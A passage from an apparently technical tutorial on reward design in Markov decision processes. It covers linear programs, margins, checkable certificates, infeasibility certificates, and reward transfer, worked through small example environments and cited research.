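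Komanduru and Honorio avoid such ties by requiring every gap to be at least 1 and minimizing the sum of the absolute rewards. They work with state-only rewards and transition probabilities estimated from data, where a gap that is zero under the estimates could be negative in the real environment. Let β be the largest margin a reward can achieve under the true probabilities when its absolute values sum to 1. They prove that if the estimated rows differ from the true ones by at most β/2 in every entry, the reward from their program makes the target optimal in the real environment. If Alice can set every R(s, a), she can avoid the problem, because the reward of 0 and −1 works for any transition probabilities.

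### Product sets and value variables

An acceptable set with several policies must be a product set to be realizable under the all-state criterion. Alice marks the allowed actions in each state and adds an unknown V(s) per state, as in the start-state program. With q(s, a) again standing for R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′, the program is:

maximize δ, subject to

- V(s) = q(s, a) for every state s and every allowed action a,
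- V(s) ≥ q(s, a) + δ for every state s and every disallowed action a,
- −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 0 for every state and action,
- δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ).

This is the start-state program with every state treated as reached.

A reward satisfies these constraints with a positive δ exactly when it realizes the product set. Suppose the constraints hold. Every policy that uses only allowed actions then has V as the solution of its value recursion, so its value is V from every state. No single change of action improves on V, so these policies are all optimal. A policy that takes a disallowed action in some state has a value at least δ below V from that state. Conversely, suppose a reward realizes the set, and let V be v*. The allowed actions are then exactly those that maximize Q*, which gives the equations and a strict gap for every disallowed action.

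For {π21, π22}, the constraints are

V(s0) = R(s0, a2) + 0.5 V(s0),

V(s1) = R(s1, a1) + 0.5 V(s0),

V(s1) = R(s1, a2) + 0.5 V(s0),

V(s0) ≥ R(s0, a1) + 0.5 V(s1) + δ.

The two equations for s1 force R(s1, a1) and R(s1, a2) to be equal. The largest δ is 3/2, as in the start-state program. A reward of 0 for a2 in s0 and −1 for every other state-action pair attains it. Here δ can exceed 1 because s1, the state with the lowest value, has no disallowed action.

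The program has |S||A| rows, however many policies the set contains. With 10 states, 3 actions and 2 allowed actions per state, the set has 1,024 policies, but the program has 20 equations and 10 margins. Alice could eliminate the value variables by computing V from any one policy in the set, as in the matrix form. This removes |S| rows and |S| unknowns, but the remaining rows may involve the rewards of many states. With value variables, each row contains V(s), one reward, the values of the possible next states and sometimes δ, which makes the program easier to write and check.

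Solving the rows for the reward gives the explicit form shown earlier for a single policy, except that the penalty A(s, a) is now 0 for every allowed action and at most −δ for every disallowed one. Lindner and colleagues prove the single-policy version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves it for discounted tasks. Setting all values to 0 and the penalty for each disallowed action to −1 gives the earlier reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for disallowed ones.

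As with the start-state version, Alice should run the test on her set before she writes the program.

### Why the shortcut can fail from the start state

The same shortcut, checking only that no neighbour of the target has a higher start value, can fail under the start-state criterion. For example, suppose both actions in s0 earn 0, while in s1 a1 earns −1 and a2 earns +1.

| Policy | Value from s0 | Value from s1 |
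|---|---|---|
| π11 | −2/3 | −4/3 |
| π12 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| π21 | 0 | −1 |
| π22 | 0 | 1 |

Take π21 as the target. Its neighbours π11 and π22 have start values of −2/3 and 0, so neither beats it from s0. But π12, which differs from π21 in both states, has a start value of 2/3.

Neither change alone increases the value from s0. Switching to a2 in s1 has no effect on that value because π21 never goes from s0 to s1. Switching to a1 in s0 takes the agent to s1, where it still chooses a1 and loses 1. Making both changes increases the value from s0.

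The all-state condition excludes the reward because it also includes an inequality for s1. In s1, the target's action is worth −1 and a2 is worth 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 1, so the inequality fails and the reward is infeasible.

Requiring a positive margin against both neighbours would reject every reward, because π21 and π22 always tie from s0. Dropping the comparison with π22 does not fix the program, as the earlier example with π22 as the target showed. The remaining comparison, with π11, holds with a margin of 2/3 even though π12 is the best policy.

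### The neighbour result of Rakhsha and colleagues

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, compare a target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, by a single overall score, but they assume that every policy visits every state. They want the target to beat every other deterministic policy by at least ε. Writing this out directly takes |A|^|S| − 1 comparisons, but they prove that the |S||A| − |S| comparisons with the target's neighbours are enough.

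The original version scores policies by their long-run average reward. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), also covers discounted reward from a start distribution. Its largest test used an environment with 100 states and two actions, where the target policy has 100 neighbours among about 1.3 × 10³⁰ other policies. Solving the version of the problem that changes only the reward took 0.61 seconds on average.

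#### The gap to a neighbour

The proof uses the identity for a single switch, here written as the gap between a policy and its neighbour. In discounted form, if π′ takes a in state x and otherwise copies π, then

V^π(s0) − V^π′(s0) = ρ^π′(x) · [V^π(x) − Q^π(x, a)].

The last factor is the advantage lost in the changed state. Rakhsha and colleagues state the identity for average reward, with long-run visit frequencies in place of discounted visits. They derive it from the same kind of general identity used earlier in this section to prove sufficiency.

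The visit counts are the neighbour's, which may differ from the target's. Suppose the target is π11 and the reward is 0 for a1 and −1 for a2. Each time a policy takes a2 in s0, it loses 1. The neighbour π21 stays in s0 for 2 discounted visits, so the gap is 2. Using the target's 4/3 visits would incorrectly give a gap of 4/3.

Applied to the counterexample, the identity shows what goes wrong:

| Neighbour of π21 | Its visits to the changed state | Advantage lost there | Gap in start value |
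|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 4/3 (to s0) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| π22 | 0 (to s1) | −2 | 0 |

A lost advantage of −2 means that the switch in s1 gains 2. Multiplying by zero visits hides this gain from the start-state comparison.

#### Why every state must be visited

Rakhsha and colleagues divide the gap by the neighbour's visits to the changed state to find the sign of the lost advantage. If the visits are positive and the neighbour scores no better than the target, its action in that state is no better than the target's. The comparisons then imply Ng and Russell's condition in every state. If the visits are zero, the comparison gives no information about that state.

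Without the assumption, the result is false when ε = 0, as the counterexample shows. When ε > 0, the comparisons still imply that the target is best, but no reward can satisfy them if the target never visits some state where more than one action is available. Banihashem and colleagues allow policies to leave states unvisited, and they remark that the method does not carry over to their problem.

With discounting, the weaker assumption that the target reaches every state is enough. A neighbour behaves exactly like the target until it first enters the changed state, so it reaches that state too.

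Alice can also satisfy the assumption by using the start distribution that turns the start-state criterion into the all-state one. If the agent starts in s0 or s1 with equal probability, the counterexample reward gives π21 an average value of −1/2 and π22 an average value of 1/2. The neighbour comparison now shows that π21 is not optimal.

### Comparing the sizes of the programs

The choice of program matters in the earlier environment, which has 10 states, 3 actions and a target that reaches 4 states. Under the start-state criterion, comparing one of the 729 acceptable policies with all other policies takes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 rows. Under the all-state criterion, the target is the only acceptable policy, and Alice has to choose the target's action in all 10 states.

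With value variables, both criteria give 30 rows, but the all-state rows are stricter. The start-state criterion has 18 plain inequalities for unreached states. The all-state criterion turns 6 of them into equations and adds a margin to the other 12. If Alice has no preference in those states and allows every action there, all 18 become equations.

The table gives the number of rows in each program, excluding the bounds on rewards and margins. The unknowns are the 30 rewards, the margin, and 10 values in the programs that use them.

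| Program | Criterion | Rows | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies compared | start-state | 59,048 (728 equations, 58,320 inequalities) | 31 |
| Fringe only | start-state | 6,560 (728 equations, 5,832 inequalities) | 31 |
| Value variables | start-state | 30 (4 equations, 8 margins, 18 plain inequalities) | 41 |
| Matrix form | all-state | 20 (all margins) | 31 |
| Value variables | all-state | 30 (10 equations, 20 margins) | 41 |

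## Interpreting a reward that the program returns

The solver returns a number R(s, a) for every state-action pair, together with a margin. What Alice can prove from these numbers depends on the program she wrote.

A positive margin from the all-state program proves that the acceptable policies are optimal from every state. Every other policy has a value at least δ lower from at least one state, though it may tie with the acceptable ones from others. A positive margin from the start-state program proves that the acceptable policies, and no others, are optimal from s0. It proves nothing about states that the acceptable policies never reach. Both results hold only for the transition probabilities and discount factor that Alice entered.

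### Checking the answer without trusting the solver

A third party can confirm either claim without running a linear program or listing policies. The checker needs the environment, the reward, the allowed actions and one number V(s) for each state. For each of the |S||A| state-action pairs, the checker computes q(s, a), the reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state, and compares it with V(s). Under the all-state criterion, q(s, a) must equal V(s) for every allowed action and be less than V(s) for every other action. These are the constraints of the value-variable program, so a reward that meets them realizes the product set.

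If the reward is 1 for a2 in s0 and for a1 in s1, and 0 otherwise, and V is 2 in both states, then the q-values of a1 and a2 are 1 and 2 in s0, and 2 and 1 in s1. Comparing each of these four q-values with V proves that π21 is the only policy optimal from every state.

The start-state check is looser because it applies the strict comparisons only in states the agent can reach with allowed actions. In all other states, V(s) only has to be at least as large as each q(s, a). In the example, V(s1) can be any number that is at least 2 and less than 4. With V(s1) = 3, taking a1 in s0 is worth at most 1.5, less than the 2 from staying, so π21 and π22 are the only policies optimal from s0. No policy can earn 3 from s1, and the check does not determine which action is best there.

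In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed certificates of this kind for model checkers, programs that compute quantities such as the probability that a system ever fails. They list four reasons to distrust such a program: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in outside components such as commercial linear-programming solvers. They proved their certificates sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a verified checker from the proof. Their problem has no discounting, so some of their certificates need a second list of numbers to rule out false solutions. With a discount factor below 1, the value update has only one fixed point, so V alone is enough.

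Rounding matters most when acceptable policies have to tie. Realizing {π21, π22} under the all-state criterion requires the two rewards in s1 to be exactly equal. If the solver returns −1 for one and −0.9999999 for the other, only one policy is optimal. Using exact fractions avoids this problem. Strict inequalities are safer because an error much smaller than the margin cannot reverse them.

### What the margin measures

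The start-state margin depends on both how much value a wrong action loses and how often the agent visits the state where it takes that action. By the gap identity, the start-value gap to a neighbour policy is the product of these two quantities.

Suppose the agent starts in s1 with probability 0.01 and in s0 otherwise, all rewards lie between −1 and 0, and Alice accepts only π21. Policies π21 and π22 differ only in s1, and they visit s1 only when they start there. The gap between them is therefore

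0.01 · [R(s1, a1) − R(s1, a2)],

which is at most 0.01. The reward of 0 for π21's actions and −1 for the others attains this. It puts π22 at 0.01 below π21, π11 at about 1.33 below and π12 at 2 below, so the best margin is 0.01. If both starts are equally likely, the same reward puts π22 at 0.5 below and π11 at 1 below, and the best margin is 0.5. The wrong action in s1 costs 1 each time in both cases. Only its frequency has changed.

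A margin of 0.01 can also come from a trivial mistake that the agent makes often. Suppose the agent always starts in s0, and the reward is −0.0075 for a1 in s0 and 0 for everything else. Policy π11 makes 4/3 discounted visits to s0, so it falls 0.01 short of π21. The margin is the same as in the first case, although the penalty for a single wrong action was 133 times as large there.

The margin δ of the all-state program measures how much value a wrong action loses. For {π21} its best value is 1 under any start distribution. Alice can also use δ to work out how accurate a learner has to be, because if every estimated Q-value is off by less than δ/2, the action with the highest estimate is always allowed. But δ doesn't measure how much experience the learner needs to get estimates that accurate. If only one run in a hundred starts in s1, there is a 37% chance that none of the first hundred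 do, and in that case a learner that stays in s0 has no data from s1. Alice should therefore report the value lost by each wrong action separately from the number of visits. She should also report the reward range, because multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies both margins by 100.

A larger margin does not make a reward a better description of what Alice wants. Lazzati and Metelli classify margin maximization as a heuristic for choosing among rewards that explain the same behaviour, and they consider it justified mainly when the aim is to imitate an expert.

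### What a good start value implies elsewhere

In practice a learner usually ends up with a policy that is only close to optimal from s0. To see what this implies about another state y, let D(s) again be the policy's shortfall from state s, and let T be the step at which the agent first enters y. Define the discounted chance of reaching y as

h(y) = expected value of γᵀ, counting 0 if the agent never enters y.

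The losses before step T are never negative, and from that step on the shortfall is D(y). So D(s0) ≥ h(y) · D(y), and if h(y) is positive,

D(y) ≤ D(s0) / h(y).

The earlier result of Stachurski and colleagues covers the special case in which D(s0) is zero.

Dividing by h(y) can make the bound useless. Suppose the agent always enters y for the first time at step 10. With γ = 0.5, h(y) is 1/1024, so a policy within 0.001 of the best start value could fall short of the best value from y by as much as 1.024. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, no shortfall can exceed 2, so once the start shortfall reaches 0.002 the bound excludes almost nothing. With γ = 0.95, h(y) is about 0.6, and a start shortfall of 0.001 limits the shortfall from y to about 0.0017.

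The bound can also be exact. When the agent starts in s1 with probability 0.01, π22 has an average shortfall of 0.01 under the reward of 0 and −1. Dividing by the 0.01 chance of reaching s1 gives 1, which is the true shortfall of π22 from s1. If the agent never reaches y, h(y) is zero and there is no bound.

### Two rewards that differ only off the path

Two rewards can both pass the start-state check and still lead to opposite behaviour. Both rewards below penalize a1 in s0 by 1 and do not penalize a2 there. The first also penalizes a1 in s1, and the second penalizes a2 in s1.

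| Reward | (s0, a1) | (s0, a2) | (s1, a1) | (s1, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

From s0, π21 and π22 earn 0 under both rewards. The other two policies earn −4/3 and −2, and which one earns less depends on the reward. Both rewards therefore realize {π21, π22} with a margin of 4/3, and an agent that starts in s0 and acts optimally never leaves s0. But if something puts the agent in s1, its best action there is a2 under the first reward and a1 under the second.

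Maximizing the margin does not determine which action is chosen in s1. The largest margin for {π21, π22} is 2, and it requires a reward of −1 for both actions in s1, so the choice between them is left to chance. If Alice instead fixes a margin of 1 and asks for the smallest change to an old reward, she may get either reward in the table, depending on the old one. Under the all-state criterion, she would have to decide which actions she accepts in s1. Specifying {π22} gives her a reward like the first, {π21} gives her one like the second, and {π21, π22} requires equal rewards for both actions in s1.

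### The grid-world experiment

Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent trained on a reward from their algorithm finds the acceptable policies. They used a textbook grid of four columns and three rows, with one wall, a goal cell and a fire cell. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the run ends when it enters the goal or the fire. With probability 0.35, it slips and moves at right angles to the direction it chose.

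The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. In cells next to the fire, they choose a safe direction at right angles to their route and rely on slips to make progress. The learner used Q-learning, which estimates a Q-value for each state-action pair and updates an estimate after every step. Abel and colleagues trained it separately with the designed reward and with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They averaged 50 runs for each reward, and each run had 250 episodes of 10 steps.

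After each episode, Abel and colleagues scored how similar the learner's greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, was to the nearest acceptable policy. A score of 1 means a perfect match. With the designed reward, the learner quickly found an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, its score levelled off slightly lower. The usual reward favours different policies, so they do not read the lower score as a failure of that reward.

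In the main text, a score of 1 means that the learner's greedy policy is identical to an acceptable policy, but the appendix limits the comparison to the states on the greedy policy's trajectory. A learner can therefore get a perfect score while choosing wrong actions in other cells. The score fits the start-state criterion but does not test the all-state one.

The two criteria may agree on this task. If the two policies are the only acceptable ones and the reward realizes that set from the start state, each policy must be able to reach every cell where the agent still has a choice. Otherwise, a policy that differed from it only in the unreached cells would have the same start-state value and would also belong to the set. The two criteria agree in that case, though a single trajectory may still miss many of the cells.

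### When the transitions change

Optimality from every state is still optimality in one environment. In the running example, the following two rewards both realize {π21} under the all-state criterion. One gives 0 for a2 in s0 and for a1 in s1, and −1 otherwise. The other gives 1 for either action in s0, 0 for a1 in s1, and −1 for a2 in s1. The first rewards taking a particular action, whereas the second mainly rewards being in s0.

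If the effects of the two actions in s0 are swapped, so that a1 stays and a2 leads to s1, π21 is still the only optimal policy under the first reward. Under the second, staying in s0 is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1.5, so the agent switches to a1. Which result is right depends on whether Alice wanted the action or the place, and her list of policies for the old environment does not show which.

#### Small changes

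For a single target policy, the all-state margin does give some protection. Let V be the target's values in the old environment, and let w be the difference between the highest and lowest of them. Suppose the change moves at most a share d of the probability in any row of the transition table. Each q(s, a) computed with the old V then shifts by at most e = γdw. Carrying this error through all later steps shifts the target's values by at most e/(1 − γ), and the value of a single deviation followed by the target by no more than that. The target therefore remains the only optimal policy as long as

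2γdw / (1 − γ) < δ.

The reward for being in s0 gives V = 2 in s0 and V = 1 in s1, so w = 1. This reward has a margin of 0.5 and tolerates any change that moves less than a quarter of the probability in each row. The reward for the action gives V = 0 in both states, so w = 0 and it tolerates any change.

The start-state criterion offers no such protection when acceptable policies leave states unreached. Under the first reward from the earlier table, if a2 in s0 sends the agent to s1 once in a thousand times, π21 incurs a penalty whenever that happens, and only π22 remains optimal. π21 loses only about 0.001 in start-state value, but the reward no longer realizes {π21, π22}.

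#### Several known environments

If Alice knows in advance which environments the agent may face, she can put all their constraints into one program. Abel and colleagues state in Proposition 4.6 that this takes polynomial time. With value variables, each environment has its own V, but all share the same R. Five environments with 10 states and 3 actions each then need 150 rows and 81 unknowns.

Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 is the earlier result that this program may have no solution even when each environment has one separately. They take it to mean that Alice must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. This conclusion holds for the state-only rewards in their proof, but it is too strong for a product set under the all-state criterion with unrestricted rewards, because the reward of 0 and −1 then works under any transitions.

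A solution to the pooled program covers only the listed environments. If Alice requires a single V for all of them, the same reward also works in any weighted mixture of them, because every row is linear in the transition probabilities once V and R are fixed. This requirement is stricter, however, and may leave no solution if she has restricted the reward.

### Carrying an inferred reward to a new environment

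Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face the same problem when they infer a reward from an expert in one environment and use it in another. Many rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour in the new environment. Work from 2025 addresses how to choose among them without further information.

Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over a bounded set of the rewards that fit. If the expert is optimal and deterministic, the rescaled average in each state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. In every other state, each action gets 1 divided by the number of actions available there. For an expert who stays in s0 in the running example, this is the average of the two rewards in the earlier table, plus 1, because the two rewards favor opposite actions in s1 and the differences cancel.

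This reward was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In a new environment where every action moves the agent in the opposite direction, the resulting policy still largely repeated the expert's actions. Averaging thus gives a reward tied to actions, which is a poor choice if the expert cared about the destination.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) maximize performance under the worst reward that fits the evidence. Their framework also measures how much the ambiguity can reduce performance in a given application. In the paper on averages, they warn that worst-case choices can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute.

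Neither rule recovers the missing information, but observing the expert in a second environment can. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a reward inferred from two experts transfers better the more their environments' transition laws differ, as measured by an angle between those laws.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. They prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations in the available environments. The other does not, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of those environments reveal.

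In one test, Villin and colleagues gave a learner 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states and five actions, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. The loss averaged 0.18 over repeated trials when the reward was learned in a single environment, which was worse than the 0.15 from simply copying the expert's actions. Choosing among ten diverse environments reduced the loss to 0.03.

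These experts randomize, choosing better actions more often, so their behaviour also shows how much better one action is than another. Alice's list of deterministic policies does not contain this information, so she would learn less about the reward from the same number of environments.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) makes the remaining choice explicit by fixing, before any transfer, the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. This selects one reward from all those that explain the expert. Alice makes a similar choice when she picks V. The reward for the action and the reward for being in s0 correspond to different value vectors, and no check in the original environment can determine which one she should carry over. She can decide by specifying which policies she would accept in a second environment and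 adding these requirements to the program as constraints.

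## Interpreting the answer that no reward exists

If the largest margin is zero, Algorithm 1 returns ⊥. Alice can check a reward by comparing a few numbers, but from ⊥ alone she can't verify that no reward exists or see why. With an infeasibility certificate, she can do both. The certificate is a list of weights that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 > 0, and the policies with nonzero weights are the ones that conflict.

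### A worked certificate

Suppose the agent starts in s0 or s1 with equal probability, and Alice accepts π11 and π22. With each policy's name standing for its visitation vector, the four vectors are

π11 = (1, 0, 1, 0), π12 = (1, 0, 0, 1), π21 = (0, 3/2, 1/2, 0), π22 = (0, 3/2, 0, 1/2),

and they satisfy

1/3 π12 + 2/3 π21 = 1/3 π11 + 2/3 π22 = (1/3, 1, 1/3, 1/3).

Two agents each pick a policy at random before each run. The first follows π12 with probability 1/3 and π21 otherwise. The second follows π11 with probability 1/3 and π22 otherwise. On average, each agent takes every action in every state as often as the other does, so they earn the same under any reward. But if a reward realized {π11, π22}, the second agent would earn the best possible value and the first would earn less, so no such reward exists.

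The weights are unequal because π11 and π12 make one discounted visit to s1, while π21 and π22 make half a visit. The latter two therefore need twice the weight for the actions in s1 to balance.

### The general certificate

Under the start-state criterion, no reward realizes an acceptable set exactly when some weighted average of unacceptable visitation vectors lies in the affine hull of the acceptable ones. The weights in a weighted average are nonnegative and sum to one. The affine hull also includes combinations with some negative weights, provided all the weights still sum to one. The affine hull of one point is therefore the point itself, that of two points is the whole line through them, and that of three points not on a line is a plane.

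One direction is quick to prove. Suppose a reward gives every acceptable policy the value v and every unacceptable policy a lower value. Then every point in the affine hull of the acceptable vectors also has the value v, because the weights in an affine combination sum to one. Any average of unacceptable vectors has a value below v, so it cannot lie in the hull.

The converse needs a theorem of the alternative, a result that says that exactly one of two systems of linear conditions has a solution. Pick an acceptable policy g as a reference. The reward must satisfy

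(ρ^g − ρ^h) · R = 0 for every other acceptable policy h,

(ρ^g − ρ^b) · R > 0 for every unacceptable policy b.

The version that fits this mix of equations and strict inequalities is Motzkin's, from his 1936 thesis, which appears in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem*. If no R satisfies the constraints, there are weights y_b ≥ 0, not all zero, and weights z_h of either sign such that

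Σ y_b (ρ^g − ρ^b) + Σ z_h (ρ^g − ρ^h) = 0.

Scale the weights so that the y_b sum to one, and rearrange:

Σ y_b ρ^b = (1 + Σ z_h) ρ^g − Σ z_h ρ^h.

The left side is a weighted average of unacceptable vectors. The weights on the right sum to one, so the right side lies in the affine hull of the acceptable vectors. If only one policy is acceptable, there are no equations, and the result reduces to Gordan's theorem of 1873.

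For the all-state criterion, Alice can use the same certificate with any start distribution that covers every state.

#### Why a certificate always exists

*A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) covers 60 versions of the theorem with one short algebraic proof. The proof first scales each strict inequality so that the gap is at least 1, then removes the unknowns one at a time. It isolates an unknown in every inequality that contains it and requires each of its lower bounds to be no larger than each of its upper bounds. Every new inequality is a sum of old ones with nonnegative weights. Once all the unknowns are gone, the remaining inequalities contain only numbers. If the original constraints had no solution, one of these inequalities is false, and the weights that produced it are the certificate.

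*Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem* (Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann, 2019) proves the result in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proof builds on a formalized simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs.

#### Getting the weights from the solver

Removing unknowns one by one is too slow for large programs, but Alice doesn't need to. Most solvers return a "dual value" for each row, which measures how much the optimum would improve if that row were slightly looser. When the bounded version of Algorithm 1 has an optimum of zero, these dual values are the certificate.

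The dual values of the fringe rows and of the cap on ε sum to one. Since the optimum is zero, the cap and the lower bounds of −1 on the rewards have dual values of zero. The upper bounds of 0 could still leave a nonnegative leftover vector. But all visitation vectors have the same total, so the leftover entries sum to zero and must each be zero. The certificate therefore involves only acceptable and fringe policies.

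A solver that works with decimals may return a margin of 10⁻¹², which could be exactly zero or a tiny positive number. Ball's proof also works within the rational numbers. If the discount factor, start probabilities and transition probabilities are fractions, the entries of the visitation vectors are too, and a failed set has a certificate in exact fractions that anyone can check by multiplying and adding.

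### What the certificates look like

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set of all visitation vectors, including those of randomized policies, as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' vectors, meaning all their weighted averages. This set has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is two for the running example. With equal start probabilities, the four deterministic policies' vectors are the corners of a trapezoid. Its diagonals join π11 to π22 and π12 to π21, and cross at (1/3, 1, 1/3, 1/3), the point in the certificate.

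For any reward, the optimal vectors form a face, as *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) notes for tasks with a fixed number of steps. A trapezoid has nine faces (four corners, four sides and the whole figure), which equals the number of sets that passed the all-state test. If the agent always starts in s0, π21 and π22 are the same point, so the figure is a triangle. A triangle has seven faces (three corners, three sides and the whole figure), and seven sets passed the start-state test.

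Faces also show which policies a failed set would need to include. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes faces and their affine hulls for a broad class of processes that eventually stop. In a finite environment, visitation vectors satisfy linear flow equations and have no negative entries, so each face comes from setting some entries to zero. The smallest face that contains the acceptable vectors sets to zero only the entries that no acceptable policy uses. Every policy whose vector lies on that face is optimal under any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal.

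### Ties

The simplest certificate is a tie, in which one acceptable policy and one unacceptable policy have the same visitation vector. For example, the acceptable policy π21 and the unacceptable policy π22 tie when the agent starts in s0. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* labels this example the "Steady State Case".

Alice can find ties without computing any vectors. Two deterministic policies share a vector exactly when they agree in every state they reach. If an acceptable policy shares its vector with an unacceptable one, she can turn the first into the second by changing its action in one unreached state at a time. The vector never changes, but at some step the policy stops being acceptable. A set therefore contains a tie exactly when changing an acceptable policy's action in a single state it never reaches can make it unacceptable.

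A set with one policy can lack a suitable reward only if another policy ties with it. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies' visitation vectors are exactly the corners of the set of all visitation vectors. For each corner, some reward gives it a higher value than every other point, so only a policy with the same vector can match its value under that reward.

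Alice can repair a tie in three ways.

- **Add the variants.** She accepts every policy that agrees with an acceptable one in the states it reaches. This always removes the tie, but she gives up any say over the unreached states. Miura also lets her leave a policy unclassified, and if she leaves these variants unclassified the effect is the same.
- **Widen the start distribution.** She gives some unreached states a positive start probability. The acceptable set stays the same, but the agent's behaviour from the new start states now counts. A tie remains if the two policies differ only in states that they still don't reach.
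- **Adopt the all-state criterion.** This removes every tie between different policies. The agent's start doesn't change, but Alice must now specify the right actions for every state.

Eight sets in the running example fail from s0, all because of ties. The table shows how the first two repairs affect each set. With equal start probabilities, the second repair gives the same result as the third.

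| Acceptable set | With variants added, start in s0 | Original set, equal start probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| {π21} | {π21, π22} | passes |
| {π22} | {π21, π22} | passes |
| {π11, π21} | {π11, π21, π22} | passes |
| {π12, π22} | {π12, π21, π22} | passes |
| {π11, π22} | {π11, π21, π22} | fails |
| {π12, π21} | {π12, π21, π22} | fails |
| {π11, π12, π21} | all four | fails |
| {π11, π12, π22} | all four | fails |

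All the enlarged sets pass, but "all four" is a trivial task because it allows any behaviour. In larger environments, a set may still fail after Alice has added the variants. The sets in the last four rows fail with equal start probabilities because widening the start distribution removes the tie but exposes a conflict.

### Conflicts

In a conflict, no unacceptable policy has the same vector as an acceptable one, and the contradiction appears only when Alice combines several policies, as in the certificate for {π11, π22}. The extended abstract calls its XOR example, {π12, π21}, the "Entailment Case".

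Abel and colleagues give a more natural example in a blog post, where a robot should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both policies pass through every cell of the loop, so a reward that makes both optimal makes both directions optimal in every cell. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells is then optimal too.

#### Letting acceptable policies differ in value

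Alice can switch to the looser version of realization, in which acceptable policies may differ in value. This resolves some conflicts but cannot break a tie.

Take {π11, π12, π21} with equal start probabilities. Its certificate has a negative weight:

π22 = π21 + 1/2 π12 − 1/2 π11.

If the three acceptable policies have equal value, π22 must have that value too. But a reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives π11 an average value of 2, π12 a value of 1, π21 a value of 1/2 and π22 a value of 0, so a threshold of 1/4 separates the acceptable policies from π22. Abel and colleagues use a set of the same form to prove that the looser version, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, can realize sets that the standard one can't.

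The repair changes the task in two ways. An agent that maximizes this reward will choose π11, so Alice no longer treats the three policies as equally good. She accepts the other two only if learning stops short of the optimum. The start probabilities also matter more. If the agent starts in s1 only one time in ten, π21 has an average value of 0.1 and falls below the threshold, although it still beats π22.

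No reward exists for {π11, π22} under the looser version either. The set's certificate has no negative weights, so an average of acceptable vectors equals an average of unacceptable ones, which violates Miura's separation condition. Whenever Alice gets a certificate without negative weights, she can conclude that the looser version has no reward. If the certificate has a negative weight, she can't tell from it whether the looser version has one, because the same set may have another certificate without negative weights.

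The looser version never helps with a set of two policies. Abel and colleagues observe in their proof that single-state changes must connect the members of any realizable set without leaving the set, so two acceptable policies must differ in exactly one state. If we allow both of their actions in that state and only their shared action in every other state, then any policy that takes allowed actions in all the states it reaches has the same vector as one of the two. If such a policy were unacceptable, it would tie with an acceptable one, and the looser version would fail too. Any pair that the looser version can realize therefore passes the start-state test, so the standard version can realize it as well.

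#### Using several rewards

Alice can also use several rewards, each with a minimum value, as in Miura's solution to the XOR task. Miura proves that suitable rewards exist exactly when no unacceptable vector is a weighted average of acceptable ones. Alice needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy, because a separate reward can exclude each one.

For deterministic policies, this condition reduces to Miura's consistency condition, which excludes ties. This is because every deterministic policy's vector is a corner, and a corner is never an average of other points. Using several rewards can therefore resolve any conflict, but it cannot resolve a tie.

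With equal start probabilities, two rewards are enough for {π11, π22}. The first gives −1 for a2 in s1 and has a minimum of −3/4. The second gives 1 for a1 in s0 and for a2 in s1, and has a minimum of 1/4.

| Policy | Value under the first reward | Value under the second reward | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| π12 | −1 | 2 | no |
| π21 | 0 | 0 | no |
| π22 | −1/2 | 1/2 | yes |

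The conflict returns if the agent may randomize. The mixture of π12 and π21 from the certificate earns −1/3 and 2/3, which meets both minimums even though both policies are unacceptable. No choice of rewards and minimums can exclude this mixture while accepting both π11 and π22, because its value vector is also an average of theirs.

The next table compares the three kinds of requirement for two acceptable sets, with equal start probabilities.

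| Requirement | Impossible exactly when | {π11, π22} | {π11, π12, π21} |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, acceptable policies tie for best | an average of unacceptable vectors lies in the affine hull of the acceptable ones | impossible | impossible |
| One reward with a threshold | an average of unacceptable vectors is also an average of acceptable ones | impossible | possible |
| Several rewards with minimums | a single unacceptable vector is an average of acceptable ones | possible | possible |

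Miura does not give an algorithm for checking these conditions or for finding the smallest number of rewards.

#### Changing the set or the state

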